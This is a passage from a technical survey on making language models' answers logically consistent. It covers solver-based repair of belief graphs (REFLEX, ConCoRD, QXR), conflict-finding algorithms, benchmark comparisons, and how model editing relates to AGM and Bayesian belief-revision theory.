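Kassner and colleagues claim that the repaired graph is a faithful explanation of REFLEX's answer, meaning that it accurately represents the process that led to the answer. This is largely true by design for the system as a whole, because the solver's only input is the graph, so the chosen option depends only on the statements and rules in it. A chain of thought isn't guaranteed to be faithful, because a model can write out reasoning and then give an answer that doesn't depend on it.

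The final graph is still an edited record of that process. REFLEX deletes the rules its solution breaks, which were 3% to 4% of the applicable ones on the test questions, and some of those rules were evidence against the answer. Someone who saw only the final graph for the ice question would read that heating ice melts it and that melting ice results in a puddle. They would need the original graph and its weights to learn that the model had at first labeled the conclusion false, or how close the alternatives came to being chosen.

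Kassner and colleagues say explicitly that they make no claim about the internal workings of the T5 model. REFLEX starts with a hypothesis, prompts the model for premises that would entail it, and then checks that the model accepts them. But a model can accept a premise without having used it to reach its answer. In the ice example, the model accepted both premises and the rule but denied the conclusion, so its denial must have come from something else. When a model accepts both the premises and the conclusion, the premises may be the reason, or the model may have memorised the conclusion. To tell which, a researcher could change a premise inside the network and see whether the answer changes too. An update graph records this kind of effect.

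Even as an account of the whole system, the explanation is incomplete, because the deepest premises in the graph have no premises of their own and their labels come straight from the network. REFLEX gives such statements less influence, but its chains of reasoning still end with them. A faithful explanation can also be false, as the river delta case shows. Its main benefit may be that it reveals which false belief led to the error. Kassner and colleagues found the graphs very useful for this, but they did not test whether other people did.

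### Later and larger models

Kassner and colleagues expected REFLEX to work with larger models such as ChatGPT but didn't test this, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on one since. The T5 model they used is far weaker than current systems, so we can't tell from their 2023 consistency scores how much a solver would add today. The closest evidence comes from a later test of maieutic prompting and from studies of other model-written graphs.

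In *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how well maieutic prompting detects false statements, using GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B. They compared it with asking the model directly whether each statement is true and with their own method, BTProp. F1 measures how well a method finds the false statements.

| Test set and model | Measure | Asking directly | Maieutic prompting | BTProp |
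|---|---|---|---|---|
| FELM-Science, GPT-3.5 | F1 | 42.1 | 27.2 | 56.5 |
| | Accuracy | 81.6 | 82.6 | 81.6 |
| FELM-Science, Llama 3 8B | F1 | 44.0 | 22.9 | 51.3 |
| | Accuracy | 80.6 | 79.2 | 82.8 |
| FactCheckGPT, GPT-3.5 | F1 | 53.6 | 35.0 | 60.2 |
| | Accuracy | 71.5 | 72.2 | 75.3 |
| FactCheckGPT, Llama 3 8B | F1 | 50.8 | 39.8 | 55.3 |
| | Accuracy | 60.5 | 66.8 | 72.6 |

Maieutic prompting was about as accurate as asking directly, or better, but its F1 was 11 to 21 points lower, probably because it missed many of the false statements. The comparison is somewhat unfair to it. Hou and colleagues chose the decision threshold that maximised F1 for each method, but maieutic prompting seems to give only a verdict, with no threshold to adjust, as they report no ranking scores for it. They also tested it on questions other than the commonsense ones it was designed for.

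Hou and colleagues argue that earlier methods go wrong by treating a model's confidence as accurate. BTProp also has the model write a tree of related statements, but it uses a sample with known answers to measure how often the model gives each level of confidence to true and false statements. In one such sample, the model gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 65% of the true statements and 32% of the false ones. If a statement is equally likely to be true or false beforehand, a confidence of 0.95 therefore raises its probability only to about 0.67, or odds of about 2 to 1. ConCoRD would use odds of 19 to 1 for the same confidence.

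BTProp then computes the probability that the original statement is true, given the confidences in the whole tree. In an example from Hou and colleagues, the model gives a confidence of 0.1 to a true statement about what determines a star's temperature. With the sample's figures, that confidence alone gives a probability of 0.29. Suppose the tree adds a statement that the original implies, with confidence 0.95, and one that contradicts the original, with confidence 0.1. The probability rises to 0.43. A second such pair raises it to 0.59, so it takes four correctly judged statements to overturn one bad answer. ConCoRD or REFLEX would need fewer because they give more weight to confident answers.

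The results also cast doubt on explanations as a source of evidence. BTProp expands its trees by splitting a statement into parts, asking the model for premises that support or contradict it, and asking for a corrected version. Hou and colleagues tested each strategy on FELM-Science with GPT-3.5 and measured AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen false statement as more doubtful than a randomly chosen true one. Premises alone gave 70.2, worse than the 75.5 from simply asking the model. Corrections alone gave 77.4, and all three strategies together gave 79.1. Generating premises is the strategy closest to maieutic prompting, and in this test it helped only in combination with the others.

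More recent models are much better at writing graphs, at least when the graph is a plan for answering a question. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models on 2,417 questions that take two to four steps to answer. An arrow in their graphs means that one step needs the answer to another, not that one statement entails another, and they don't use a MaxSAT solver. Given the steps and their answers, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew the arrows almost perfectly, with F1 scores of about 0.99. When the models had to work out the steps as well, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 89% of the correct dependencies, GPT-5 81% and Llama 3.1 8B 34%. The most common mistakes here were leaving out steps or connecting them wrongly, which resembles the missing rules in REFLEX.

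Liu and colleagues also measured how much wrong arrows matter, using 446 questions for which Llama 3.1 70B had drawn a valid but incorrect graph. When they only included the graph in the prompt, the answers' F1 was 0.620 with the incorrect graph and 0.622 with the correct one. When they computed the answer's probability from the graph, F1 was 0.599 with the incorrect graph and 0.657 with the correct one. A solver also computes with its graph, so errors in the rules are likely to affect it in the same way. Even with the correct graphs, the answers were no more accurate than a vote over ten sampled chains of thought (56.8% against 57.2%), but the computed probabilities were better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.795 against 0.766).

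Whether a graph seems to help can depend on what it is compared with. *GraphEvoResearcher* (October 2026) tested a method that has a model revise its answer using an explicit reasoning graph. The method beat a majority vote with the same number of model calls by 12 to 34 points on three test sets, but the lead largely disappeared on two of them when the model reasoned step by step before each vote. The tests used only 50 questions per set, so the exact margins are uncertain. Kassner and colleagues compared REFLEX's accuracy only with that of its base model answering directly, although REFLEX uses hundreds of calls per question. A vote over sampled chains of thought would be a tougher comparison and could use much less compute than REFLEX.

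## Finding conflicts among many claims or over many questions

ConCoRD and maieutic prompting look for contradictions by running a classifier on pairs of statements, but some contradictions only appear among three or more statements. Any two of "A is taller than B", "B is taller than C" and "C is taller than A" can be true together, but all three can't. The sparrow contradiction also needs three statements, but a classifier will probably still flag "a sparrow is a bird" against "a sparrow has no feet", because it has learned that birds have feet. It has no such background knowledge about A, B and C.

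He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles*, prove that a set of claims can be inconsistent even when every pair of claims in it is consistent. Their general construction amounts to a timetabling problem. Suppose four meetings must fit into three time slots, and six claims, one for each pair of meetings, state that the two meetings take place at different times. Any five of the claims can hold together, because the two meetings in the missing claim can share a slot, but all six can't. Checking every group of up to five claims would therefore miss the conflict.

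Checking pairs also takes many model calls as the number of claims increases, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of claims. Thirty claims make 435 pairs, and 100 claims make 4,950. Checking every subset of 30 claims would take more than a billion calls.

### Cycles in models' comparisons

Language models produce cycles like the one about heights. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to compare items by date, and US cities and states by position. For each model, they looked for a single order that fitted its answers and calculated the share of pairs whose answers they would have to reverse to match that order.

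On three sets of 20 dated items, DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.7%, 9.5% and 1.1%, and o4-mini scored 14.7%, 14.7% and 3.7%. Models with 16 billion parameters or fewer scored between 23% and 84%. The highest scores probably reflect a simpler fault than cycles of three. If a model gives one answer per pair, some order always agrees with at least half of its answers. A score well above 50% therefore suggests that the model often affirmed both "X came before Y" and "Y came before X", which a pairwise check would catch.

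Finding the smallest set of comparisons to reverse is NP-complete, so Lin and colleagues used an approximation that ranks items by how many others the model placed below them, which makes their scores upper bounds. The resulting order is always consistent, but they could recover the true order only when the model made few errors.

### Minimal conflicts and hitting sets

A minimal inconsistent subset is a group of claims that can't all be true, but becomes consistent if we remove any one of them. The three height claims form such a group. If we add "the sky is blue", the group is still inconsistent, but it is no longer minimal. (The cores that a MaxSAT solver finds are inconsistent groups too, though they need not be minimal.)

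A hitting set contains at least one claim from every minimal inconsistent subset, or conflict. Deleting a hitting set makes the remaining claims consistent because it removes at least one claim from each conflict. If a deletion leaves any conflict intact, the remaining claims are still inconsistent.

Here are five claims with two overlapping conflicts:

1. Ann is taller than Bob.
2. Bob is taller than Cal.
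3. Cal is taller than Ann.
4. Cal is taller than Dee.
5. Dee is taller than Bob.

Claims 1, 2 and 3 form one cycle, and claims 2, 4 and 5 form another. Claim 2 is in both, so deleting it breaks both cycles. Keeping it would mean deleting two other claims, one from each cycle. Without claim 2, Cal is the tallest, Bob is the shortest, and Ann and Dee are somewhere in between.

Choosing the smallest hitting set means assuming the fewest errors. If each claim has an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong, an error in claim 2 alone is nine times as likely as any particular pair of errors that would also explain the conflicts. There are four such pairs, so the single error is still more likely than all of them together. But if claim 2 came from a medical record and the others from gossip, choosing the smallest set would reject the wrong claim. Weighted MaxSAT handles this by giving each claim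 its own penalty for being rejected.

### Using a language model to locate conflicts

QXR, a method from He et al., needs no rules or translation into logic. A language model receives any number of claims and replies only "consistent" or "inconsistent".

To locate a conflict, QXR uses QuickXplain, a search procedure that Ulrich Junker published in 2004. Suppose there are eight claims and only claims 2 and 7 conflict. The search runs roughly as follows:

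1. The judge finds claims 1 to 8 inconsistent.
2. Claims 5 to 8 alone are consistent, so the conflict needs something from claims 1 to 4.
3. Claims 3 to 8 are consistent, so it needs claim 1 or claim 2.
4. Claims 2 to 8 are inconsistent. Claim 2 is therefore part of the conflict, and claim 1 is unnecessary.
5. Claim 2 with claims 5 to 8 is inconsistent, so claims 3 and 4 are unnecessary.
6. Claim 2 with claims 7 and 8 is inconsistent, which rules out claims 5 and 6.
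7. Claims 2 and 8 are consistent, so claim 7 is part of the conflict.
8. Claims 2 and 7 are inconsistent, and the search ends.

QXR then repeatedly deletes the claim that appears in the most unresolved conflicts until it has broken every conflict it found. This greedy rule never deletes more than 1 + ln m times the smallest number of claims that would break them all, where m is the number of conflicts. QXR then has the judge check the remaining claims and starts again if they are still inconsistent.

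The method can also search several groups of claims separately, such as one group per document or event, and combine the conflicts it finds before deleting anything. But He and colleagues treated the whole list as one group in their experiments. Each round then finds only one conflict, and all the claims in it tie for deletion. In the height example, the first round might find claims 1, 2 and 3 and delete claim 1. The second would find claims 2, 4 and 5 and delete one of those, so QXR would remove two claims when deleting claim 2 alone would resolve both conflicts. The experiments therefore don't test the benefit of deleting a claim shared by several conflicts.

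### The cost in calls

The search above takes eight calls, while checking all pairs of eight claims takes 28. The total text the judge reads falls by less, from 56 claims to 37, because the early calls in the search contain most of the list.

QuickXplain finds a conflict of k claims among N with a number of calls proportional to k log N. He and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better. If the list contains a single conflict between two claims and the judge never errs, any method needs at least nine yes/no answers in the worst case for 30 claims, and 13 for 100. Each further conflict needs its own search, while checking every pair takes the same number of calls however many conflicts there are, so QXR suits long lists with few conflicts.

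Choosing the smallest set of claims to delete is NP-hard in general, but it is easier when conflicts don't overlap much. If the claims split into groups that share no claims and have no conflicts between them, a solver can repair each group separately, as BeliefBank's does for each animal or plant. He et al. extend this to groups that overlap in a tree-like way, where an exact method can work through the tree one group at a time. They don't claim that real documents meet this condition exactly.

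### Results on fact-checking data

He and colleagues built lists of about 30 claims from two fact-checking datasets, VitaminC and FEVER. Each VitaminC list had 24 to 28 compatible claims and 2 to 6 planted claims that each contradicted one of the others. For comparison, they gave the same models the whole list in one prompt and asked for a mutually consistent subset.

The table shows the VitaminC results. Precision is the share of kept claims that belong to the correct subset, and recall is the share of the correct subset that the method kept.

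| Model | Precision, one prompt | Recall, one prompt | F1, one prompt | Precision, QXR | Recall, QXR | F1, QXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 0.979 | 0.854 | 0.909 | 0.956 | 0.975 | 0.965 |
| Claude 4 | 0.956 | 0.877 | 0.913 | 0.938 | 0.983 | 0.960 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.980 | 0.730 | 0.827 | 0.973 | 0.990 | 0.981 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.984 | 0.926 | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.995 | 0.975 |
| Mistral Large | 0.955 | 0.603 | 0.724 | 0.968 | 0.978 | 0.972 |

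QXR's main advantage is that it keeps more compatible claims. With a single prompt, models tended to drop many of these along with the contradictory ones. Some of this loss may have occurred because the models had to copy out the full text of every claim they kept. On FEVER, F1 was 0.848–0.976 with one prompt and 0.976–0.985 with QXR.

QXR lowered precision on VitaminC for four of the five models, so it usually left more contradictions in place. For a list of 26 compatible claims and four planted ones, GPT-OSS-120B's average scores would mean that QXR kept 25.9 compatible and 1.2 planted claims, while the single prompt kept 24.1 and 0.4. QXR's list would typically still contain a contradiction, which matters more than F1 to someone who needs a consistent list.

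Every planted conflict in VitaminC is a pair, and each one in FEVER consists of a claim and the evidence against it, so these datasets hardly test whether looking beyond pairs helps. He and colleagues also didn't run a pairwise classifier with a solver on them, arguing that pairwise checks can't certify that a whole set is consistent. Their synthetic dataset does include conflicts of three claims, such as cycles of events. F1 was much lower on that dataset, at 0.724 for QXR and 0.644 for the single prompt. QXR's precision was 0.664, so about a third of the claims it kept should have been removed.

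He and colleagues also tried other wordings of the single prompt, including step-by-step reasoning and worked examples. Recall usually stayed low, but they ran these tests on a subset of the data and took QXR's scores from the full set. The subset may have been easier for Claude 4, whose F1 with the plain prompt was 0.954 on the subset and 0.913 on the full set. QXR's F1 of 0.960 is only slightly higher than Claude 4's subset score.

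### When the judge errs

If the judge wrongly reports a conflict, QXR can delete a sound claim. Suppose that in step 3 of the example the judge wrongly called claims 3 to 8 inconsistent. The search would rule out claim 2 and look for a conflict among six compatible claims. It would return a false conflict, and five of the six claims it could then delete are sound. If each answer is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all eight answers are right only about 66% of the time.

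If the judge misses a conflict, QXR stops too early. Each round begins with a question about the whole remaining list, which is the kind of judgement that He and colleagues call unreliable for long lists. Missed conflicts probably explain the contradictions that survive on VitaminC. He and colleagues prove that the final list contains none of the conflicts QXR found, but the list may still be inconsistent.

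Repeating each question and taking a majority vote would help if the errors were independent. He and colleagues' bound implies that if a judge errs 20% of the time, the majority of 25 independent votes would be wrong at most about 1% of the time. But a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, so He and colleagues suggest asking different models instead. Their experiments used one call per question.

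Larger models don't remove the need for such checks. *LogiConBench* (2026) includes a task in which a model lists every consistent way of labelling a set of statements, and the best of 14 frontier models got the list exactly right only 34% of the time. That task is much harder than giving a yes/no verdict, so the 34% score can't be used to estimate a judge's error rate.

### A series of questions about one case

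QXR starts with a complete list of claims, but in a conversation the claims accumulate one answer at a time. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) studies this setting. A model receives a set of premises, such as the rules for booking meeting rooms, and about five related questions. For each question, it must say whether the premises entail a statement, contradict it, or leave its truth unknown.

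Their system processes the answers in order:

1. The model answers the question.
2. The model translates its answer into logic. "Entailed" commits it to the statement and "contradicted" commits it to the negation, while "unknown" adds no commitment.
3. A solver checks whether the premises and all the commitments so far can hold together.
4. If they can't, the solver returns a group of commitments that clash.
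5. The model proposes a repair. It can change its latest label, weaken the latest commitment or withdraw earlier ones. The system prefers repairs that withdraw the fewest earlier commitments, and among those it prefers to keep the latest label.
6. If two attempts fail, the system changes the latest answer to "unknown".

In the paper's example, a model answers that meetings A and B can overlap. It later answers that every overlap respects the room's capacity, although an overlap of A and B would exceed it. The solver finds the conflict, and the system changes the first answer to "unknown". This fits poorly with the stated preference for revising the later answer.

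Salla and colleagues built 390 cases of four kinds: relational puzzles, scheduling, policy rules, and cases with missing information. They measured set consistency, the share of series whose answers can all be true together with the premises. They also measured revision cost, the average number of commitments that must change to make a series consistent. The table shows averages over five open-weight models, with running time relative to answering directly.

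| Method | Accuracy per question | Set consistency | Revision cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 0.77 | 0.52 | 2.1 | 1.00 |
| Chain of thought | 0.81 | 0.56 | 1.9 | 1.17 |
| Vote over 20 chains of thought | 0.83 | 0.59 | 1.8 | 2.65 |
| Solver check | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.8 | 1.29 |
| Solver check and repair | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.4 | 1.51 |

The rise from 0.56 to 0.94 in Salla and colleagues' abstract is for DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest scores of the five models. Its accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.85, compared with 0.84 for chain of thought and 0.86 for the vote. The vote improved consistency only slightly because it settles each question separately.

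As with BeliefBank, the solver uses the same condition that the score measures, so a large rise in set consistency is unsurprising. The condition is also weaker than correctness. Suppose the premises only establish that a meeting is in room 1 or room 2. The right label for "the meeting is in room 1" is "unknown". A model that answers "entailed" is wrong, but it passes the solver's check as long as it doesn't later place the meeting in room 2.

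Answering "unknown" to everything would give perfect set consistency. Salla and colleagues report that the share of "unknown" answers changed by less than one percentage point, and conclude that the gains don't come from abstaining. That small change is hard to reconcile with their solver-only version, which uses "unknown" when an answer clashes. In a second test, that version raised DeepSeek-R1's set consistency from 0.62 to 0.92. Changing one answer in each of the repaired series would add about six percentage points to the "unknown" share, unless other answers changed from "unknown" to something else.

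The method also depends on the translation in step 2, which was correct for 91% to 95% of sampled answers, depending on the kind of case. The paper gives two different sample sizes, 25 and 40 per kind, so the exact rates are uncertain. At 93% per answer, about 30% of five-question series would contain at least one mistranslation if errors were independent. Salla and colleagues found that every failure in the sample made the system fall back to "unknown", so it lost an answer but didn't certify a false one. Orvalho and colleagues checked their models' translations of scheduling problems against a reference version of each problem, which a system in ordinary use wouldn't have.

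The experiments lack a useful comparison with a solver that answers the questions directly. Once the premises and a question are in logical form, a solver can do this by testing whether the premises rule out the statement or its negation. Its answers would be consistent with one another as long as the premises are. Salla and colleagues used solvers this way to check their benchmark's labels, but they didn't test this approach as a method.

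Results are more modest when the system has no formal premises. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure*, a 2026 study, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 493 sets of related questions. The best model, GPT-4.1, answered 83.0% of the questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7% of the sets. If a set counts as consistent only when every answer is right, the error rate alone would explain much of this gap, since a model with 83% accuracy and independent errors would get every answer right in about 47% of four-question sets. A repair method that detects contradictions with NLI raised set consistency by 6.6 points on average and accuracy by 2.8.

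### Deleting a claim or flipping its label

QXR deletes claims, while BeliefBank's solver flips their labels, but deleting a claim can have the same logical effect as flipping it. If a deletion set contains no unnecessary claims, putting any deleted claim back would recreate a conflict, so the remaining claims already entail that each deleted claim is false. In the height example, deleting "Bob is taller than Cal" leaves claims that imply Cal is taller than Ann and Ann is taller than Bob. Cal must therefore be taller than Bob, so flipping the deleted claim would add no information.

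Deleting a claim and flipping it have different effects when a repair removes too much. Suppose QXR deletes claim 1 in the first round and claim 2 in the second. The remaining claims imply that Cal is taller than Ann, Dee and Bob, but leave open whether Ann is taller than Bob. Flipping claim 1 instead of deleting it would assert that Bob is at least as tall as Ann, which nothing in the list supports.

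Deletion therefore suits claims taken from documents, because a summary can leave out a disputed sentence and there may be no source for the opposite of a claim. It also suits cases where the judge is unreliable, because a mistaken deletion loses a fact, whereas a mistaken flip adds a falsehood. Flipping suits yes/no questions that need an answer, especially when the rules are trustworthy. On BeliefBank, ConCoRD's flips corrected far more answers than they made wrong. Deleting the same answers would have removed the errors without supplying correct answers.

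Salla and colleagues' third label allows a mixture of the two. In the meeting-room example, their system changes the answer to "contradicted" if the solver can prove the opposite from the premises, and to "unknown" otherwise.

Both kinds of repair also need a way to compare changes. Revision cost counts every change equally. *Certified Coherent Reasoning for LLMs via Weighted MaxSAT and Belief-Revision Geometry* instead proposes a "coherence gap", which measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much of the model's own preference a system gives up to make its answers consistent. Switching from an answer with probability 0.9 to one with probability 0.1 gives a gap of 2.2, while switching from 0.55 to 0.45 gives a gap of 0.2.

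## Adding a new fact and deciding which beliefs give way

The solver that removes conflicts among a model's own answers can also take in a new fact from outside, without changing the base model's weights. The user adds the fact to the constraint graph as a hard constraint, runs the solver again and compares the new labels with the old ones. According to the rules in the graph, every label that changed is a consequence of the new fact.

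### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Suppose someone fixes "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" as true. The model labels "in Paris" and "in France" true, each with confidence 0.9, and "in Italy" false with confidence 0.8. Four rules connect these statements, all with the same weight w: Rome excludes Paris, Rome implies Italy, Italy excludes France, and Paris implies France. The model also labels "in Rome" false, but the hard constraint overrides that answer in every labelling, so it can't affect the choice. That leaves eight possible labellings of the other three statements.

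| Repair | Penalty for changed beliefs | Penalty for broken rules | Total at w = 1 | Total at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing else | 0 | 2w | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Drop Paris | 0.9 | w | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Drop Paris, accept Italy | 1.7 | w | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Drop Paris and France, accept Italy | 2.6 | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

At w = 1 the solver drops only the belief that the tower is in Paris. The remaining beliefs place the tower in Rome and in France but not in Italy, which could only be true if Rome were in France. At w = 2 the solver also replaces France with Italy. The switch comes at w = 1.7, where 0.9 + w equals 2.6. Below w = 0.9 the solver changes nothing, which leaves the tower in both Rome and Paris.

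Hard rules would carry the edit through whatever the model's confidences, and they would be safe here because the geography has no exceptions.

Making an edit is harder for the solver than repairing an ordinary mistake. The solver could reject the belief that a pine is a vertebrate because few of the model's other beliefs depended on it. An outdated belief was true until recently, so the model usually holds many beliefs that fit it, and overturning it takes stronger rules. If the graph also contains "French police guard the tower" (0.9) and a rule that this implies the tower is in France, the penalty for carrying the edit through becomes 3.5, and the solver does so only if w exceeds 2.6.

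The edit also changes only the statements in the graph. The base model still places the tower in Paris, so it will answer a new question about the tower as if it were there, unless the system adds the answer to the graph with rules that link it to Rome. But the edit is easy to undo, because deleting one clause and solving again restores every earlier label.

### Two experiments with outside facts

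Kassner and colleagues briefly tested this idea on BeliefBank. After the first tenth of the questions, a person corrected all the wrong beliefs in the memory, six on average. The system then answered the remaining questions with the solver as usual. The final F1 and consistency were each two points higher than the corrected beliefs alone would explain, so the corrections also improved other answers. The solver alone had reached 96.0% consistency, so two points was a sizeable share of the remaining possible gain.

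It is hard to tell how much work those two points took, because the paper doesn't state what the average of six refers to. It can't be the total for the batch, since the solver's F1 after the first batch was 72.3%, which implies far more than six mistakes among about 1,250 answers. The paper also doesn't state whether the solver could overturn a correction later. Kassner and colleagues call the result preliminary.

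Mitchell and colleagues also tested adding a fact written as an ordinary sentence. They used 2,713 questions from Natural Questions and T5 models of three sizes trained to answer them. For each question, ConCoRD received the model's four best answers and a sentence from the reference document with information about the answer. It fixed the sentence as true, and the NLI model judged how each of the four answers related to it. The solver handled each question separately, so the added sentence was the only evidence besides the base model's probabilities.

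F1 here measures word overlap between the chosen answer and the reference answer, so it isn't comparable with the F1 on BeliefBank. The last column shows the score for always picking the best of the four candidates.

| Base model | Raw answers | With the sentence | Best of the four candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 small | 0.207 | 0.225 | 0.281 |
| T5 large | 0.314 | 0.328 | 0.393 |
| T5 3B | 0.332 | 0.351 | 0.423 |

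The sentence helped every model, but it achieved only 18% to 24% of the possible gain. In a successful case, the model's first choice for Australia's first capital was Canberra. The sentence gave Melbourne as the initial capital after the federation of 1901, and ConCoRD switched to Melbourne. In a failed case, the question was when an embryo implants. The sentence gave around nine days after ovulation, with a range of 6 to 12 days, and the edit lowered the score. One candidate answer, "between 6 and 12 days", agrees with the sentence but shares only the word "days" with the reference answer, so the scoring may account for some of the measured shortfall.

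These gains are small for a method that is given the relevant sentence. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the NLI model's training data didn't prepare it for such material. They didn't compare ConCoRD with the obvious alternative of putting the sentence in the base model's prompt. The experiment also tested only the question each sentence was about, so it doesn't show whether an edit changes other beliefs. BeliefBank's two points are the only evidence on that from these two experiments.

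### Which beliefs to give up

In the Eiffel Tower example, only one labelling satisfies every rule. Many edits leave several, and then consistency can't decide between them. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, give the example of learning from a reliable source that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else. (Peter Hase also led the 2021 study of update graphs.)

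Philosophers and logicians have worked on this choice since the 1970s. *On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) introduced what became the standard theory, known as AGM after their initials. Two of the three had earlier studied changes in legal codes, where a legislator who removes one provision may have to remove others that imply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006, last revised July 2026) describes the theory in detail.

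AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set K of sentences that is closed under logic, so K contains everything that follows from its members. No one believes everything that follows from their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi read K as the set of sentences a person is committed to believing. On that reading, Macaw is committed to a sparrow having feet even though it answers that a sparrow does not.

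The theory has three operations. Expansion, written K + p, adds the sentence p and everything that now follows. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it. Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and keeps the set consistent. The Levi identity builds revision out of the other two:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p.$$

To accept that the tower is in Rome, a person first gives up the belief that it isn't, a step called contraction, and then adds the new fact. QXR's deletions are contractions because they leave a claim open instead of asserting its opposite.

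Contraction should lose as little as possible, so AGM uses the largest subsets of K that don't imply the sentence being removed. These are called remainders. For the two politicians, one remainder contains "Obama is American" but leaves out "Trudeau is Canadian", and another does the reverse. A selection function picks the best remainders, and the person keeps only the beliefs that all of them share. If neither remainder is better, the person gives up both beliefs. But because K is closed, it also contains "Obama is American or Trudeau is Canadian", which follows from either belief. This sentence is in both remainders, so the person keeps it. Adding the new fact then leaves exactly two possibilities, that both men are American or that both are Canadian.

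A MaxSAT solver can't return that answer, because it has to give every statement a label. If the model is 0.95 sure of Obama's nationality and 0.94 sure of Trudeau's, the solver makes both American. A plain list of the two beliefs, which logicians call a belief base, wouldn't produce the answer either, because the "or" sentence isn't on it. *From Doyle to AGM*, a 2026 survey, describes belief bases as more tractable, and every system in the earlier sections uses something like one.

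The closed set has the advantage that, as *From Doyle to AGM* explains, a revision that follows AGM's postulates is guaranteed to end in a consistent set. A solver with soft rules doesn't guarantee this, as the example of the tower in both Rome and France shows.

AGM has no rule for which remainders are best, but Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, which measures how useful a belief is in explaining and deciding things. A person should give up the least entrenched beliefs first, and usually keep a law of nature over a single fact. For the tower, this means keeping "Rome is in Italy", because a great deal depends on it, and giving up the belief that the tower is in France. In the solver's terms, w should be well above the confidence of any single belief about the tower.

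A solver adds up penalties, but entrenchment only ranks beliefs. A pair of beliefs is only as entrenched as the weaker one. In the earlier example of a rat judged to be a cat, seven weak rules together outweighed a correct answer and a strong rule. Under entrenchment the weak rules would lose, however many there were. The drawback is that independent evidence can't accumulate either, so ten witnesses would never outweigh one who is slightly more trusted. A solver can imitate this ranking if each belief weighs more than all the beliefs at lower levels combined.

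Two of AGM's postulates are in dispute, and both bear on solver-based editing. The Success postulate requires a person to accept every new fact, as a hard constraint does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person may reasonably find some claims too implausible to accept on any evidence. A solver can allow for this by giving the new fact a finite weight. If the model denies with confidence 0.9 that the tower is in Rome, then at w = 2 accepting the fact carries a penalty of 0.9 + 2.6 = 3.5, so the solver will reject the fact unless its weight is greater than 3.5.

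The other postulate, Recovery, requires all the old beliefs to return if a person gives up a belief and then adds it back. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample in which someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and stops believing that she had a child. A reliable source then reports that she did have one. It would be odd for the beliefs in a son and a daughter to return, since the novel was their only support.

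A solver that always starts from the model's original answers makes a similar mistake. Suppose a user fixes "Cleopatra had a child" as false, and the solver drops the beliefs that she had a son and a daughter. If the user later fixes the statement as true, both beliefs return, because the model's original answers are still in the list of clauses. To prevent this, the system would have to record where each belief came from and lower its confidence in beliefs whose source proves unreliable.

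### Revising degrees of belief

AGM treats a belief as something a person either has or lacks, while Bayesian epistemology works with credences, degrees of belief between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two core norms, that credences should obey the laws of probability and that a person who learns something new should replace their credence in each claim with the claim's probability given the new information. The two theories are historically related. According to Lin (2022), in *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology*, AGM's axioms were first meant for changes in what a person is certain of, and theorists later reinterpreted them for all-or-nothing belief.

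The Bayesian method can divide credence between the two politicians' possible nationalities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person gives Obama a 98% chance of being American and 1% of being Canadian, and gives Trudeau a 97% chance of being Canadian and 2% of being American. If the two nationalities are independent, the chance that both are American is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, and the chance that both are Canadian is 0.01 × 0.97 = 0.0097. Once the person learns that they are compatriots, only these possibilities and a few negligible ones remain, so the credences become about 67% that both are American and 33% that both are Canadian.

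This answer depends on the 2% and the 1%, which hardly mattered before the new fact was added. Swapping the two numbers would reverse the conclusion. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of background beliefs. Two people can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they started with different credences. To judge whether a model has revised its beliefs well, a researcher would need to know what the model believed beforehand, including about possibilities it considered remote. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on model editing that had checked this.

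### An edited model against an exact Bayesian one

Background beliefs and the choice among possible worlds are two of twelve open problems that Hase and colleagues list for model editing. Several others also make it hard to specify the right result of an edit. If a model accepted that the moon is made of cheese, nobody could list all the consequences. If a new species turns out to be a vertebrate, the chance that it is venomous should change, but experts may disagree about how much. An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source, so it is unclear whether the model should accept or resist it. Keeping beliefs coherent also takes computation that a system might better use for its other goals.

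Some test sets also contain claims with no definite answer, such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck". Most test sets measure whether a method can replace a true belief with a false one, but the practical goal is usually to correct mistakes, which the 2021 study found is harder. BeliefBank's small test is closer to that goal because a person corrected real errors.

A solver turns some of these difficulties into explicit settings, though it doesn't remove them. A person can give a doubtful source a low weight or change a stored confidence directly. Editing a language model's confidence is harder because the model can express 80% confidence through the probability of its next word or by writing "I am 80% sure", and changing one may not change the other.

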